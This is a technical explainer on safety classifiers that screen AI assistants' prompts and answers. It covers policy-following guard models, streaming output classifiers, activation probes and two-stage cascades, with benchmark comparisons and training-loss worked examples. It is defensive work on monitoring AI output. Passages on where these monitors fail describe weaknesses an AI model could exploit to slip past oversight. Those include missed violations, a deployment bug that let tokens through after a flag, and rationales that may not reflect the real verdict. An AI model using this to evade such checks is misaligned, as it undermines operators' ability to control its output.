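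OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B also takes a written policy as input. It reasons about the text before giving a verdict, which makes it slower than a model that answers at once. Calvi and colleagues suggest that this reasoning helps it apply unfamiliar policies by breaking them down into more familiar ones.

*OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a partly configurable platform. Each request can specify which unsafe categories to look for and how sensitive the check should be, from 0 to 1, without retraining. This is useful when an operator's rules are a selection from a standard list, but a bank that needs a category for investment advice can't create one by switching others off.

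Llama Guard combines the two approaches. It receives a taxonomy with every text, but its training examples all followed Meta's own taxonomy. Testing is needed to determine how far such a model follows a different policy in its input.

### How well classifiers follow a new policy

Inan and colleagues ran Llama Guard on OpenAI's dataset with different rules in its input. Its AUPRC was 0.837 with Meta's taxonomy, 0.847 with short descriptions of OpenAI's categories, and 0.872 with two to four examples added per category. Only the last score was higher than that of OpenAI's own service.

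The gains are small. Llama Guard did almost as well with Meta's rules as with OpenAI's, which were the correct ones for this test, presumably because the two companies agree on most hateful, sexual and violent text. The test therefore gives little evidence of how well Llama Guard would apply a rule that has no counterpart in its training data.

Further training helped more. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard on a fifth of the training data for ToxicChat, the collection of chatbot conversations, and it did about as well as an ordinary Llama 2 model trained on all of it. Learning one policy evidently helps a classifier learn another with less data.

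Calvi and colleagues designed a harder test for Shieldstral. They created a new taxonomy, separate from the one used in training, and had language models write pairs of texts, with one text violating the category being tested and the other violating a closely related category. For example, the classifier might be asked about physical violence for both texts, when one describes an assault and the other a kidnapping. A classifier that detects only general harm would flag both and be wrong about the kidnapping.

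Shieldstral had an F1 of 91.3% on this test and gpt-oss-safeguard-20B had 94.1%. Shieldstral has only 3 billion parameters, against 20 billion for OpenAI's model, so it comes impressively close. But F1 is flattering on a test with so many violations. On a validation set built in a similar way, a model that never flagged anything was right 37.8% of the time, so about 62% of the texts must have been violations. A classifier that flagged every text would have had perfect recall and a precision of 0.62:

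F1 = 2 × 0.62 × 1 / (0.62 + 1) = 0.77

The baseline for these scores is therefore roughly 77%, if the test set had a similar mix. The categories were also all general harms, such as assault, drug crime and identity theft, and ten of the twelve broad groups loosely matched a category in Shieldstral's training taxonomy. A rule like the bank's would be further from that taxonomy.

A classifier may also give the right verdict without using the rule. Li and colleagues tested for this with texts that violated a policy. They deleted only the violated rule, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B, a general language model, changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B did so in only 36%. Reordering the rules, which should not change the verdict, lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

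The first result is more worrying for an operator. If the bank obtained a licence to give advice and deleted its ban, a classifier like this might keep blocking the advice. Li and colleagues were arguing for their own model, which competes with DynaGuard, but the deletion test is simple enough for any operator to repeat. Meta had anticipated the problem and trained Llama Guard on some examples that omitted the violated category and were labelled "safe".

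Classifiers that read a policy as text also tend to do best on their own developers' tests. On AdaptiveSafety, built by Feng and colleagues, their 4-billion-parameter AdaGuard was right 89.3% of the time and DynaGuard-4B 67.3%. On DynaBench, built by DynaGuard's developers, DynaGuard-4B scored 74.2% and AdaGuard 71.8%. Even when a classifier is given the policy as text, its accuracy evidently still depends on the kinds of policy it saw in training.

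### Written rules and past decisions

An operator who gives a classifier a policy at run time can state the rules or give it examples of earlier decisions. Majumdar and colleagues compared these methods in September 2026 on posts from the social network Bluesky, using general models that accept text and images. They labelled 4,000 posts by hand, including 1,000 drawn at random from the network.

The written instructions included up to three parts: definitions of the labels, the principles behind the policy, and detailed rules with exceptions. The other method gave the models examples instead, with ten past decisions for each label and ten safe posts. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.5, reached an F1 of 0.60 on the random posts with written instructions and 0.59 with examples. Only 2.7% of these posts, about 27, violated the policy, so a difference of 0.01 is too small to show that either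 method is better.

The costs differed much more. Examples made Gemini 3.5 about 2.7 times as expensive to run and GPT-5.6 about 32 times as expensive. Gemma 4, an open model, became roughly 6.5 times slower. Most of the other open models also did worse with examples than with the full policy. Written rules look like the better default, though much of the extra cost came from images in the example posts, which a text-only assistant wouldn't have to process.

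Bluesky's own moderation system had an F1 of 0.22 on the random posts. The few posts it flagged were all violations, but it caught only 12% of the total. The general models did clearly better, but even the best missed a third of the violating posts.

Specialised guard models did worse than the general ones. On the random posts, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 with its own taxonomy and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy in its input. Llama 4 Scout, the general model Meta developed it from, had 0.44. Shieldstral had 0.13 with Bluesky's policy, while the related general model from Mistral had 0.35. Shieldstral caught 96% of the violations but flagged 34% of all posts.

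This result is disappointing given how well Shieldstral did on its developers' adaptability test. Most texts in that kind of test violate some rule, while almost none of the random posts do. Bluesky's policy is also far longer than the single questions Shieldstral learned to answer, which may have hurt it. The result doesn't carry over directly to checking a base model's output, because people wrote the posts and often included images. The researchers labeled the posts themselves instead of using professional moderators. Still, together with Li and colleagues' deletion test, the result suggests that training a model as a guard can make it worse at following somebody else's rules.

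### Training for a profession

Written rules don't help if the classifier misinterprets the text. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction applied to an asset's value to allow for risk, and hiding one could mislead investors. A classifier that has learned only the everyday meaning of the word will treat the request as harmless.

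The team, from the Korean university KAIST and KakaoBank, built a 7-billion-parameter guard model for finance, medicine and law. They collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless prompts around them. Other models generated answers and refusals. Three language models then assigned each text to one of 13 harm categories or marked it harmless, and the team kept a text only if at least two chose the same category. One category, "unqualified professional advice", is close to the bank's rule.

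ExpGuard had an F1 of 93.3% on prompts and 92.7% on answers in its developers' own test set. Detoxify, Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service scored between 0.3% and 0.6%. The paper emphasises ExpGuard's 15.3-point lead on answers over WildGuard, a general guard model, but the strongest competitor, another general model called Aegis-Guard, scored 87.2%, which is 5.5 points below ExpGuard.

The specialised training mattered mainly for prompts. When the team removed the specialised examples from the training data, F1 on prompts fell by 8 points, but F1 on answers fell only from 92.7% to 92.0%. This is probably because a technical request can be short and cryptic, while a full answer spells out what it helps the user do. If so, an operator who checks only outputs may gain less from a specialised classifier than they would expect from the headline figures.

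People with banking experience checked the finance labels and agreed closely with the language models. The medical and legal labels had no such check, so the results for those fields are less certain.

ExpGuard is a classifier built for three professions rather than for a single operator. Its policy is fixed in its weights and it returns only "safe" or "unsafe", so a bank that is allowed to give advice would get the same verdict on the same text as one that isn't.

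### Training for one platform

Roblox Guard 1.0, which Nandwana and colleagues built for their own company, is closer to the pure case of a policy classifier. Roblox's taxonomy has 25 categories. Some are familiar from toxicity classifiers, such as hate speech and violent content. Others make sense only on a platform of this kind:

- directing users off the platform
- paid random items, where the buyer doesn't know in advance what he will get
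- soliciting donations
- publishing advertisements independently

An invitation to continue a conversation on another site is harmless in most places. Roblox forbids it, presumably because it can't protect its users, many of whom are children, on other sites.

The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 384,000 examples, some of them from public safety datasets. To create the rest, the team gave a language model Roblox's policy document and had it write requests that might lead an assistant to break the rules. Other models then answered these requests and labelled the results.

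Roblox's policy experts labelled a test set of 2,872 pairs of prompt and answer by hand. Roblox Guard scored an F1 of 79.6% on it, compared with 66.3% for the general model GPT-4o and 3.5% for Llama Guard 3. A version of Roblox Guard trained only on the public datasets scored 20.3%, so most of its advantage over other guard models came from training examples based on Roblox's own policy.

Missing categories can't fully explain Llama Guard 3's result, because its taxonomy includes hate and several kinds of crime, which account for a good part of the violations in the test. Roblox probably prohibits much milder content than Llama Guard 3 does, even in the categories that the two taxonomies share, as one would expect from a service with so many young users.

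The test is less informative about the rules specific to Roblox. It has five examples of soliciting donations, two of paid random items, and seven across the two advertising categories. Roblox Guard could miss all 14 and its F1 would hardly change. Operators building a similar test should collect enough examples of their product's own rules to score them separately.

### Stating what is allowed

A usable policy needs to list permitted topics as well as forbidden ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, gives both lists for chemical weapons. The permitted list includes common medications, the properties of household chemicals and high-school chemistry. The restricted list covers acquiring, purifying and scaling up the production of restricted chemicals. Anthropic calls these lists a constitution and used them to generate training examples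 for its classifiers.

The two lists share much of their vocabulary. A classifier given only the restricted list could do quite well by flagging anything that sounds like chemistry, but it would also block a pupil's homework. The paper describes the permitted list as essential for limiting such needless refusals.

Majumdar and colleagues found something similar with policies supplied as text. The models flagged random posts most often, well above the human rate, when they had only the label definitions. Detailed rules, which included exceptions, roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%.

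The bank should therefore write its rule in two parts. The first prohibits the assistant from recommending that a customer buy, sell or hold a particular investment. The second allows it to explain what shares and bonds are, quote the published fees of the bank's funds, describe risks in general terms, and decline to give advice. Refusals need explicit permission because a classifier that reacts to topics may flag a refusal that repeats the fund's name as a recommendation.

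### Is there a line between the two?

The line between toxicity classifiers and policy classifiers is not sharp, because somebody has to choose a toxicity classifier's categories too. OpenAI and Meta disagree about violent fiction, and both change their taxonomies from time to time. Shieldstral is a mixed case because it can answer a question about hate speech as well as one about investments. Anthropic's chemistry rules are also mixed, since one company wrote them for a single domain, but the harm they concern would be severe anywhere.

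An operator can't always turn a toxicity classifier into a policy classifier by adjusting it, although the objection is right about the models and the four differences in the table are differences of degree. In Meta's tests, no threshold would have made the comment-moderation tools useful for weapons or drugs, because their scores barely distinguished unacceptable texts on those subjects from acceptable ones. Switching categories on and off doesn't help either if none of them matches the rule.

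An operator can tell which kind of rule it has by asking whether the right verdict on an answer would change in another lawful product. If it wouldn't, as with praise for a massacre, a toxicity classifier is a sensible starting point. If it would, as with investment advice, the operator has to supply the rule and test the classifier on examples from its own product, since no public benchmark will contain them. Most operators need both kinds of check, because a classifier that detects only investment advice would miss insults from the bank's assistant to a customer.

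## How a transformer turns text into a verdict

Toxicity classifiers and policy classifiers usually run on a transformer. A transformer splits the text into tokens and represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information between positions, so the vector for "shoot" differs between a sentence about a film crew and one about a murder. A token's vector after the last layer is called its hidden state. A final step, the read-out, turns one or more hidden states into raw scores called logits, which can be any positive or negative number. It then turns the logits into a verdict.

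Guard models use two types of transformer. An encoder processes each token using the tokens both before and after it. A decoder, the type behind chat models, uses only earlier tokens, because its basic task is to predict the next one. The choice affects a guard model's speed and whether it can check an answer while the base model is still writing it.

### One score per category

The simplest read-out gives an encoder one output for each category. Each output produces a logit z, and the sigmoid function converts it into a score:

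σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, large positive logits give scores near 1, and large negative ones give scores near 0. In this invented example, an assistant's answer threatens members of a religious group, and the encoder produces the logits shown. The last column shows the scores from softmax, another common function, which divides e^z for each logit z by the sum of e^z over all the logits.

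| Category | Logit | Sigmoid score | Softmax score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 1.2 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Self-harm | −3 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Sexual content | −4 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Hate | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.31 |

The sigmoid scores add up to about 1.4. They don't need to sum to one, because each is a separate estimate of whether one rule applies, and an answer can break two rules at once or none. At a threshold of 0.5, the sigmoid scores flag the threat as both violence and hate. Softmax scores always sum to one, so the high score for violence pushes hate below the threshold. Softmax also fails on harmless text. If all four logits were −5, each sigmoid score would be below 0.01, but each softmax score would be 0.25.

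*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a small encoder from Fastino Labs that uses both sigmoid and softmax. The input lists the label names before the text, with a marker before each name. A small network turns the hidden state at each marker into the logit for that label. The model uses a sigmoid to score each of the 14 harm categories, since several may apply to one answer, and softmax to choose between "safe" and "unsafe", since only one can be true.

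Fixed rules then combine the outputs. If the encoder flags any harm category, the answer counts as unsafe, even when the safe/unsafe output is "safe". This rule raised F1 by 2.1 points on one collection of answers, lowered it slightly on three others and left the average at 82.7%. The category outputs help a reviewer see what is wrong with an answer, but on this evidence they don't make the verdict more accurate.

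Another of GLiGuard's rules marks an answer as safe whenever the encoder detects a refusal. This prevents false alarms on refusals that repeat a harmful request. But if an answer opens with a refusal and then gives the harmful procedure, the encoder may classify it as a refusal, and the rule will then mark it as safe regardless of the encoder's other outputs.

Stepanov and Smechov's Opir encoders also take their labels as input, so a bank could add one for investment recommendations.

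### A verdict written as text

A decoder already has a read-out, because it has to choose the next token. It converts its last hidden state into one logit for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns these logits into probabilities. Inan and colleagues use this machinery for Llama Guard by training the decoder to write its verdict:

1. The input contains the taxonomy, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the required output format.
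2. The decoder reads all of it and computes the probability of every possible next token. "Safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token in its vocabulary.
3. The probability of "unsafe" as the first token is the score, which an operator can compare with a threshold.
4. If the decoder writes "unsafe", it continues on a new line with the codes of the violated categories, each made up of a letter and a number.

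The score is available after the first token, so an operator who doesn't need the categories can stop generation there. The decoder generates the category codes after the verdict, so identifying which rule the answer broke can't inform the verdict.

An encoder with sigmoid outputs gives each category its own score in a single run. Llama Guard doesn't, so to get such scores, Inan and colleagues ran it once for each of six categories, with only that category in the input.

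Writing also takes time, because each additional token requires another pass through the network. The generative version of Qwen3Guard writes a severity label, a category and, for answers, whether the text is a refusal. In Zaratiana and colleagues' speed tests on texts of 64 tokens, Qwen3Guard took 426 milliseconds with 8 billion parameters and 421 with 4 billion, so halving the model's size barely reduced the time. Google's ShieldGemma, with 27 billion parameters, took only 85 milliseconds because it writes a single "yes" or "no". For an operator who wants a faster guard model, shortening the output is therefore a better first step than looking for a smaller model.

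The advantage shrinks on long answers because a large model takes longer to process them. At 1,024 tokens, ShieldGemma took 314 milliseconds and the larger Qwen3Guard took 486.

### A yes/no question

*Shieldstral* describes a decoder that never has to write anything. Its input ends with the text to judge, after a yes/no question about that text, and the read-out computes logits for only two tokens, "yes" and "no". Softmax over these two gives the score:

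s = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

Suppose the bank's question is whether the answer recommends a particular investment, and the logits are 2.0 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no":

s = e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^0.5) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65) = 0.82

The score depends only on the gap between the two logits, so 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same score. It equals the sigmoid of that gap, here σ(1.5). Shieldstral's default threshold of 0.5 flags a text whenever "yes" has the higher logit. At a threshold of 0.9, the "yes" logit would have to exceed the "no" logit by about 2.2.

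Llama Guard's score is a share of the probability spread over the whole vocabulary, so any probability assigned to irrelevant words lowers it. Shieldstral's method uses only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so irrelevant words don't affect the score. But a badly formatted input still gets a normal-looking score, even if the decoder would have written something other than "yes" or "no".

Shieldstral needs a separate pass through the network for each question. It can't reuse its computation on the answer, because the question comes first in the input and influences the hidden state of every token after it. Llama Guard can check a list of categories in one run, and an encoder can score each category separately in a single pass.

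### A score at every token

The methods described so far usually judge a finished answer. To cut off an answer midway, a guard model needs an updated score as each token arrives. Decoders suit this task well because their tokens draw only on earlier ones, so a new token leaves the previous hidden states unchanged. The guard model can store those states and process only the new token, whereas an ordinary encoder would have to process the whole answer again.

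The output classifier in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers is a decoder with an extra output, called a value head, that produces one logit at every token. Sharma and colleagues train it to predict from the answer so far whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score at any token exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. For an answer with T tokens t₁ to t_T, the loss is

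L = λ · L_NTP(t₁…t_T) + Σ L_BCE(y, p(y = 1 | t₁…t_k)), summed over k = 1 to T

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and p is the predicted probability of harm after k tokens. L_BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is −ln(p) for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one, so it is largest when a prediction is confident and wrong. L_NTP is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. Including it helps preserve the decoder's general language ability, and λ sets its weight.

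There are two natural choices for p. One is the score at the current token, and the other is the running maximum, the highest score at any token so far. Consider an invented harmless answer of four tokens:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at this token | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Highest score so far | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

At a threshold of 0.6, the system would stop this answer at the third token, and the lower score at the fourth would come too late. The running maximum reflects this because a spike also raises the loss at every later token. The cross-entropy part of the loss is 1.89 with the scores at each token and 2.74 with the running maximum, so training with the maximum penalizes isolated spikes more heavily.

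The drawback of the running maximum is that each prediction teaches the network only about the token with the highest score, which can make training unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore blend the two:

p = (1 − ω) · (score at this token) + ω · (highest score so far)

The weight ω rises steadily from 0 at the start of training to 1 three-quarters of the way through. The classifier therefore starts training with the stable version and finishes with the version that matches how it is used.

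The complete system, with an input and an output classifier, added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the base model. Stopping an answer also depends on the software around the classifier. An error in an early deployment let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* also describes a streaming version, which labels every token as safe, controversial or unsafe. The Qwen Team reports a modest loss of accuracy compared with the version that classifies complete text. Some loss is hard to avoid, because a classifier has less evidence when it has only part of an answer.

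### Reasoning before the verdict

Some decoders write out an argument before they give a verdict. *RSafe* (2025), a paper on guard models of this kind, describes them as a function with two stages:

rationale = G_reason(policy, text)

verdict = G_decision(rationale)

For the bank, the rationale might be that the answer names a share fund, tells the customer to put most of his savings there, and doesn't fall under the exception for general explanations, so the verdict would be a violation. Llama Guard has to evaluate all of this before it produces its first token, whereas a reasoning model can work through an exception in the policy one step at a time.

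OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models work this way. *CourtGuard* (2026), which tested the smaller of the two, shows how an operator sets one up. The first part of the input sets the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, the three levels listed in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025). The second part contains the written policy, and the third contains the user's prompt and the assistant's answer. The model returns its reasoning and its final verdict in separate channels, so software can act on the verdict without parsing the reasoning.

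The two models are large but use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. OpenAI's documentation for the larger model, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, lists 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for each token. The smaller has 21 billion, with 3.6 billion active. Even so, a model that writes 300 tokens of reasoning at 150 tokens a second takes two seconds to reach a verdict, which is far too long for a check on every few words of a live answer.

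*RSafe* argues that reasoning makes moderation transparent, because a reader can trace each blocking decision to a violation named in the rationale. This helps a reviewer who has to handle a complaint. But the rationale is generated text, and it may not describe what led the model to its verdict. Adjusting such a model is also harder than moving a threshold. An operator could read the probability of the final label, but it will probably be close to 0 or 1 once the rationale contains a conclusion.

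Reasoning may not make up for a lack of specific training. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, the larger safeguard model scored only 46.3% on OpenAI's internal test with multiple policies, and the general model GPT-5 scored 43.2%. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than its reasoning models.

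Sharma and colleagues found something similar when they compared their trained classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model prompted to reason step by step before judging. The trained classifiers blocked more jailbreaks and cost less, despite using a smaller model. However, the researchers were testing their own classifiers, in a single domain for which they had plenty of training data. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends reasoning for other cases, where a domain is too nuanced for small classifiers, developers lack examples, or a well-explained label matters more than speed.

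Operators can also limit how much a guard model reasons. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), a study from NVIDIA, examines caps on the length of the reasoning and trains models that can give a verdict with or without it. An operator could then ask for an immediate verdict on most answers and a reasoned one on the rest.

OpenAI limits the computation and delay added by its internal reasoning model, Safety Reasoner. It uses smaller, faster classifiers to select which content the model assesses, and in some cases it runs the model alongside the product so that the answer isn't held up. Maginative reports that safety reasoning has still used up to 16% of OpenAI's total computing power in some recent launches.

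### Probes

A guard model normally reads text that the base model has already processed, so the two networks do much of the same work twice. A probe avoids this by reading the base model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while it writes the answer. Cunningham and colleagues use a linear probe, which has no layers of its own. At each token t, it calculates

p_t = σ(W · ψ_t + b)

Here ψ_t is a vector that joins the activations from all the base model's layers at that token. W contains one learned weight for each number in ψ_t, and b is a learned constant. The calculation is a weighted sum followed by a sigmoid.

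The probe adds very little computation. For a base model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, it needs about 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Cunningham and colleagues modified the simple probe by averaging its logits over 16 consecutive tokens during training, so that one odd token can't stop an answer. In use, they replace this with a moving average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because it requires storing only one number.

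The second change concerns a weakness of losses that count every token equally. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph on the history of chemistry, and then one continues harmlessly while the other turns to making a weapon. The label applies to the complete answer, so the paragraph appears once in a harmful example and once in a harmless one. An ordinary loss pushes the score for it towards 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each token by

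w_t = e^(z_t/τ) / Σ e^(z_k/τ), summed over all scored tokens k

where z is the averaged logit and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high logits. They set τ to 1. Take a harmful answer with just two scored tokens, the first from the harmless opening with a logit of −3 and the second from the harmful part with a logit of 2. The weights are 0.007 and 0.993. Without them the loss would be 3.18, nearly all of it from the opening. With them it is 0.15, so the probe can give the opening a low score at little cost. If the complete answer were harmless, the same two logits would produce a weighted loss of 2.11, because the false alarm at the second token would get nearly all the weight.

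On a collection of past jailbreak attempts, the probe did better than the smaller of two separate classifiers and almost as well as the larger, which Anthropic had built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Both training changes helped, and so did reading all the layers instead of a few. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, which would be a serious drawback if its verdict were final.

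A probe also works only with the base model whose activations it was trained on. A developer who replaces the base model has to train a new probe, and a customer who reaches the model through a remote service usually can't use one. Because a probe relies on the base model's processing, it is less clearly a separate check.

### Two-stage cascades

A cascade runs a classifier that needs little compute on every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a second classifier that uses more. The first classifier can raise many false alarms, because its flag triggers a second check rather than a refusal. It must miss few attacks, though, since the second classifier never checks what the first one lets through. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of their known attacks.

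The average cost of checking an exchange is

cost = c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two classifiers and e is the share of exchanges that the first one escalates. In Anthropic's first cascade, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second classifier's cost is 1, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43. The first classifier accounts for 77% of that, even though it is the cheap one, because it has to process everything.

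This cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier Anthropic had tried before. The second classifier was a newer model running on more efficient software, and by itself it used three times less compute than its predecessor, so the two-stage design accounted for only a factor of about two.

The final system replaces the first classifier with a probe. With c₁ close to zero and 5.5% of traffic escalated, average compute falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, an eightfold reduction that agrees with what Cunningham and colleagues measured. The final system used about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. That baseline was compute-heavy, though, and the reduction is closer to 29-fold when compared with the older pair of input and output classifiers.

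When the probe escalates an exchange, its own logit still counts towards the verdict:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose the probe gives a chemistry student's question a logit of 1.0 and the separate classifier gives it −2.0. The final logit is 0.55 − 0.90 = −0.35, which corresponds to a score of 0.41. At a threshold of 0.5, the student would get the answer. On the jailbreak attempts, the errors of the probe and the separate classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, so averaging corrects more of them.

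Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, recording its decisions without enforcing them. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, or about one in 110 of those that the probe escalated. The second classifier therefore mostly clears harmless queries, which makes such a sensitive probe tolerable.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first classifier in OpenAI's cascade for biology decides only whether the content concerns biology, whereas Anthropic's first classifier looks for signs of a jailbreak. A topic filter is easier to build and harder to fool with innocent phrasing, but it will probably escalate far more legitimate traffic on a product for biologists.

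### Small encoders and large decoders

Several developers argue that ordinary classification doesn't need a decoder with billions of parameters. GLiGuard has 0.3 billion parameters, and the smallest Opir model is built on an encoder with 32 million. The table combines results from their developers' tests. Accuracy is the average F1, measured on answers only in GLiGuard's tests and on a mixture of prompts and answers in Opir's. Latency is the time to check a 1,024-token text. A dash means the model wasn't in that comparison.

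| Guard model | Type | F1, GLiGuard's tests | F1, Opir's tests | Latency, GLiGuard's tests | Latency, Opir's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opir-edge (32-million-parameter base) | Encoder | – | 62.4% | – | 9 ms |
| GLiGuard (0.3 billion) | Encoder | 82.7% | 69.1% | 73 ms | 29 ms |
| Opir-multitask-large | Encoder | – | 80.5% | – | 26 ms |
| WildGuard (7 billion) | Decoder | 82.4% | 76.5% | – | 243 ms |
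| Qwen3Guard-Gen (8 billion) | Decoder | 84.1% | 74.6% | 486 ms | 91 ms |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 (8 billion) | Decoder | – | 80.6% | – | 98 ms |
| ShieldGemma (27 billion) | Decoder | 66.5% | – | 314 ms | – |

Encoders were consistently faster at checking a single text, but the size of their lead depends on who measured it. Zaratiana and colleagues advertise up to 17 times lower latency, based on texts of 64 tokens. At 1,024 tokens, the advantage over the 8-billion-parameter decoder Qwen3Guard was 6.6-fold. Stepanov and Smechov measured Qwen3Guard at 91 milliseconds, compared with 486 in the first study, probably because they ran it on vLLM, software for serving language models quickly. In their test, GLiGuard was only about three times faster.

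Stepanov and Smechov overstate their own lead too, claiming that all four Opir models are at least ten times faster than Nemotron Safety Guard. By their own measurements, only the smallest is. The largest was just under four times faster but handled fewer texts per second than Nemotron (51 against 62), so an operator with heavy traffic might save nothing by choosing it.

The accuracy figures are even less settled. GLiGuard came within 1.4 points of the best decoder in its own developers' tests but finished eighth of 11 models in tests by Opir's developers. Opir-multitask-large almost matched the best decoder in its own developers' tests, but four of those tests came from two collections that had also supplied some of its training data. Without those four, its average falls to 75.8%, compared with 78.9% for Nemotron. A good small encoder can evidently compete with decoders many times its size,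 but neither set of tests shows that it will do so on somebody else's data.

GLiGuard also has a weakness that leads to false alarms and is not visible in its average score. On XSTest, a collection built around harmless requests that look harmful, it had an F1 of 74.3% on answers, compared with 94.7% for WildGuard and 92.1% for Qwen3Guard. Zaratiana and colleagues acknowledge that GLiGuard, their encoder, is too sensitive to harmless trigger words. An operator whose users discuss medicine or crime should give this weakness more weight than a point or two of average F1.

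Among decoders, size has little effect on benchmark scores. ShieldGemma, the largest model in the table, did worst in GLiGuard's tests. Within the Qwen3Guard family, going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised average F1 on English answers only from 82.0% to 83.9%. Shieldstral's developers report that their 3-billion-parameter model averages 84.9% on their text tests and matches or beats models nearly seven times its size there. However, Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally caught more jailbreaks, so size may matter more against determined attackers than on public benchmarks.

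Decoders keep a clearer advantage when the policy is long. Opir accepts at most 4,096 tokens for the labels and text combined, so Meta's moderation policy of more than 26,000 words would not fit. An encoder can work from a list of short labels, but an operator whose rules depend on detailed exceptions will probably need a decoder.

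## How guard models are trained on labelled examples

A guard model learns which texts to flag by training on labelled examples. Each example pairs a text with the verdict the developer wants. For the bank's assistant, an answer that tells a customer to put his savings into a particular share fund gets the label 1, for a violation. An answer that explains what a share fund is gets the label 0. During training, software compares the classifier's scores with these labels and adjusts its weights to bring the scores closer to the labels.

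### One example and one training step

Developers usually measure the gap between score and label with binary cross-entropy, the loss that Anthropic's streaming classifier applies at every token. For a text with label y and score p, it is

L = −y · ln(p) − (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)

Suppose early in training the classifier gives both of the bank's answers a score of 0.2. The recommendation violates the rule, so its loss is −ln(0.2) = 1.61. The explanation is acceptable, so its loss is −ln(0.8) = 0.22. If the classifier had given the recommendation a score of 0.01, the loss would have been 4.61.

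The software then calculates how the loss would change with each weight. For a sigmoid score, the slope of the loss with respect to the logit is p − y, which is −0.8 for the recommendation and 0.2 for the explanation. Training therefore pushes the recommendation's logit up four times as strongly as it pushes the explanation's logit down.

In an invented classifier, the hidden state for the recommendation contains only two numbers, 1 and 2. The logit is the first weight times 1, plus the second weight times 2, plus a constant. In one training step with a learning rate (the size of the step) of 0.1, each weight rises by 0.1 × 0.8 times the number it multiplies, so the first rises by 0.08 and the second by 0.16. The constant rises by 0.08.

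| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First weight | −0.50 | −0.42 |
| Second weight | −0.30 | −0.14 |
| Constant | −0.29 | −0.21 |
| Logit | −1.39 | −0.91 |
| Score | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Loss | 1.61 | 1.25 |

In a real guard model, each training step also changes weights in the layers below, is based on an average over several examples, and is far smaller. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard with a learning rate of 0.000002 for 500 steps, about one pass through their data. For a decoder that writes its verdict, the equivalent loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct word. If "unsafe" was correct and had a probability of 0.2, the loss is again 1.61.

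It helps to know where these steps lead. Take a group of texts that the classifier can't tell apart, and let q be the share of them labelled as violations. Their average loss is

−q · ln(p) − (1 − q) · ln(1 − p)

which is lowest when p = q. The score therefore drifts towards the share of violations among the training examples that look alike to the classifier.

One consequence is that the mixture of examples affects how strict the classifier is. If half of a group of borderline texts violate the rule, their score settles near 0.5. Doubling the number of acceptable ones lowers it to 0.33, and a threshold of 0.5 no longer catches them. The Qwen Team observed this effect in preliminary experiments for the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*: with twice as many safe examples, their model began to pass borderline texts it had previously flagged. (The report later describes the model trained on extra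 safe examples as the strict one, which is probably a slip.)

### Llama Guard: labels from experts

People assigned every label in the training data for Meta's Llama Guard. Inan and colleagues took conversations that Anthropic had published for research on harmlessness, kept only the first prompt of each, and had one of Meta's Llama models write new answers, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team, which normally attacks models to find weaknesses, then gave each prompt and answer pair four labels: whether the prompt was safe, whether the answer was safe, and the category of each.

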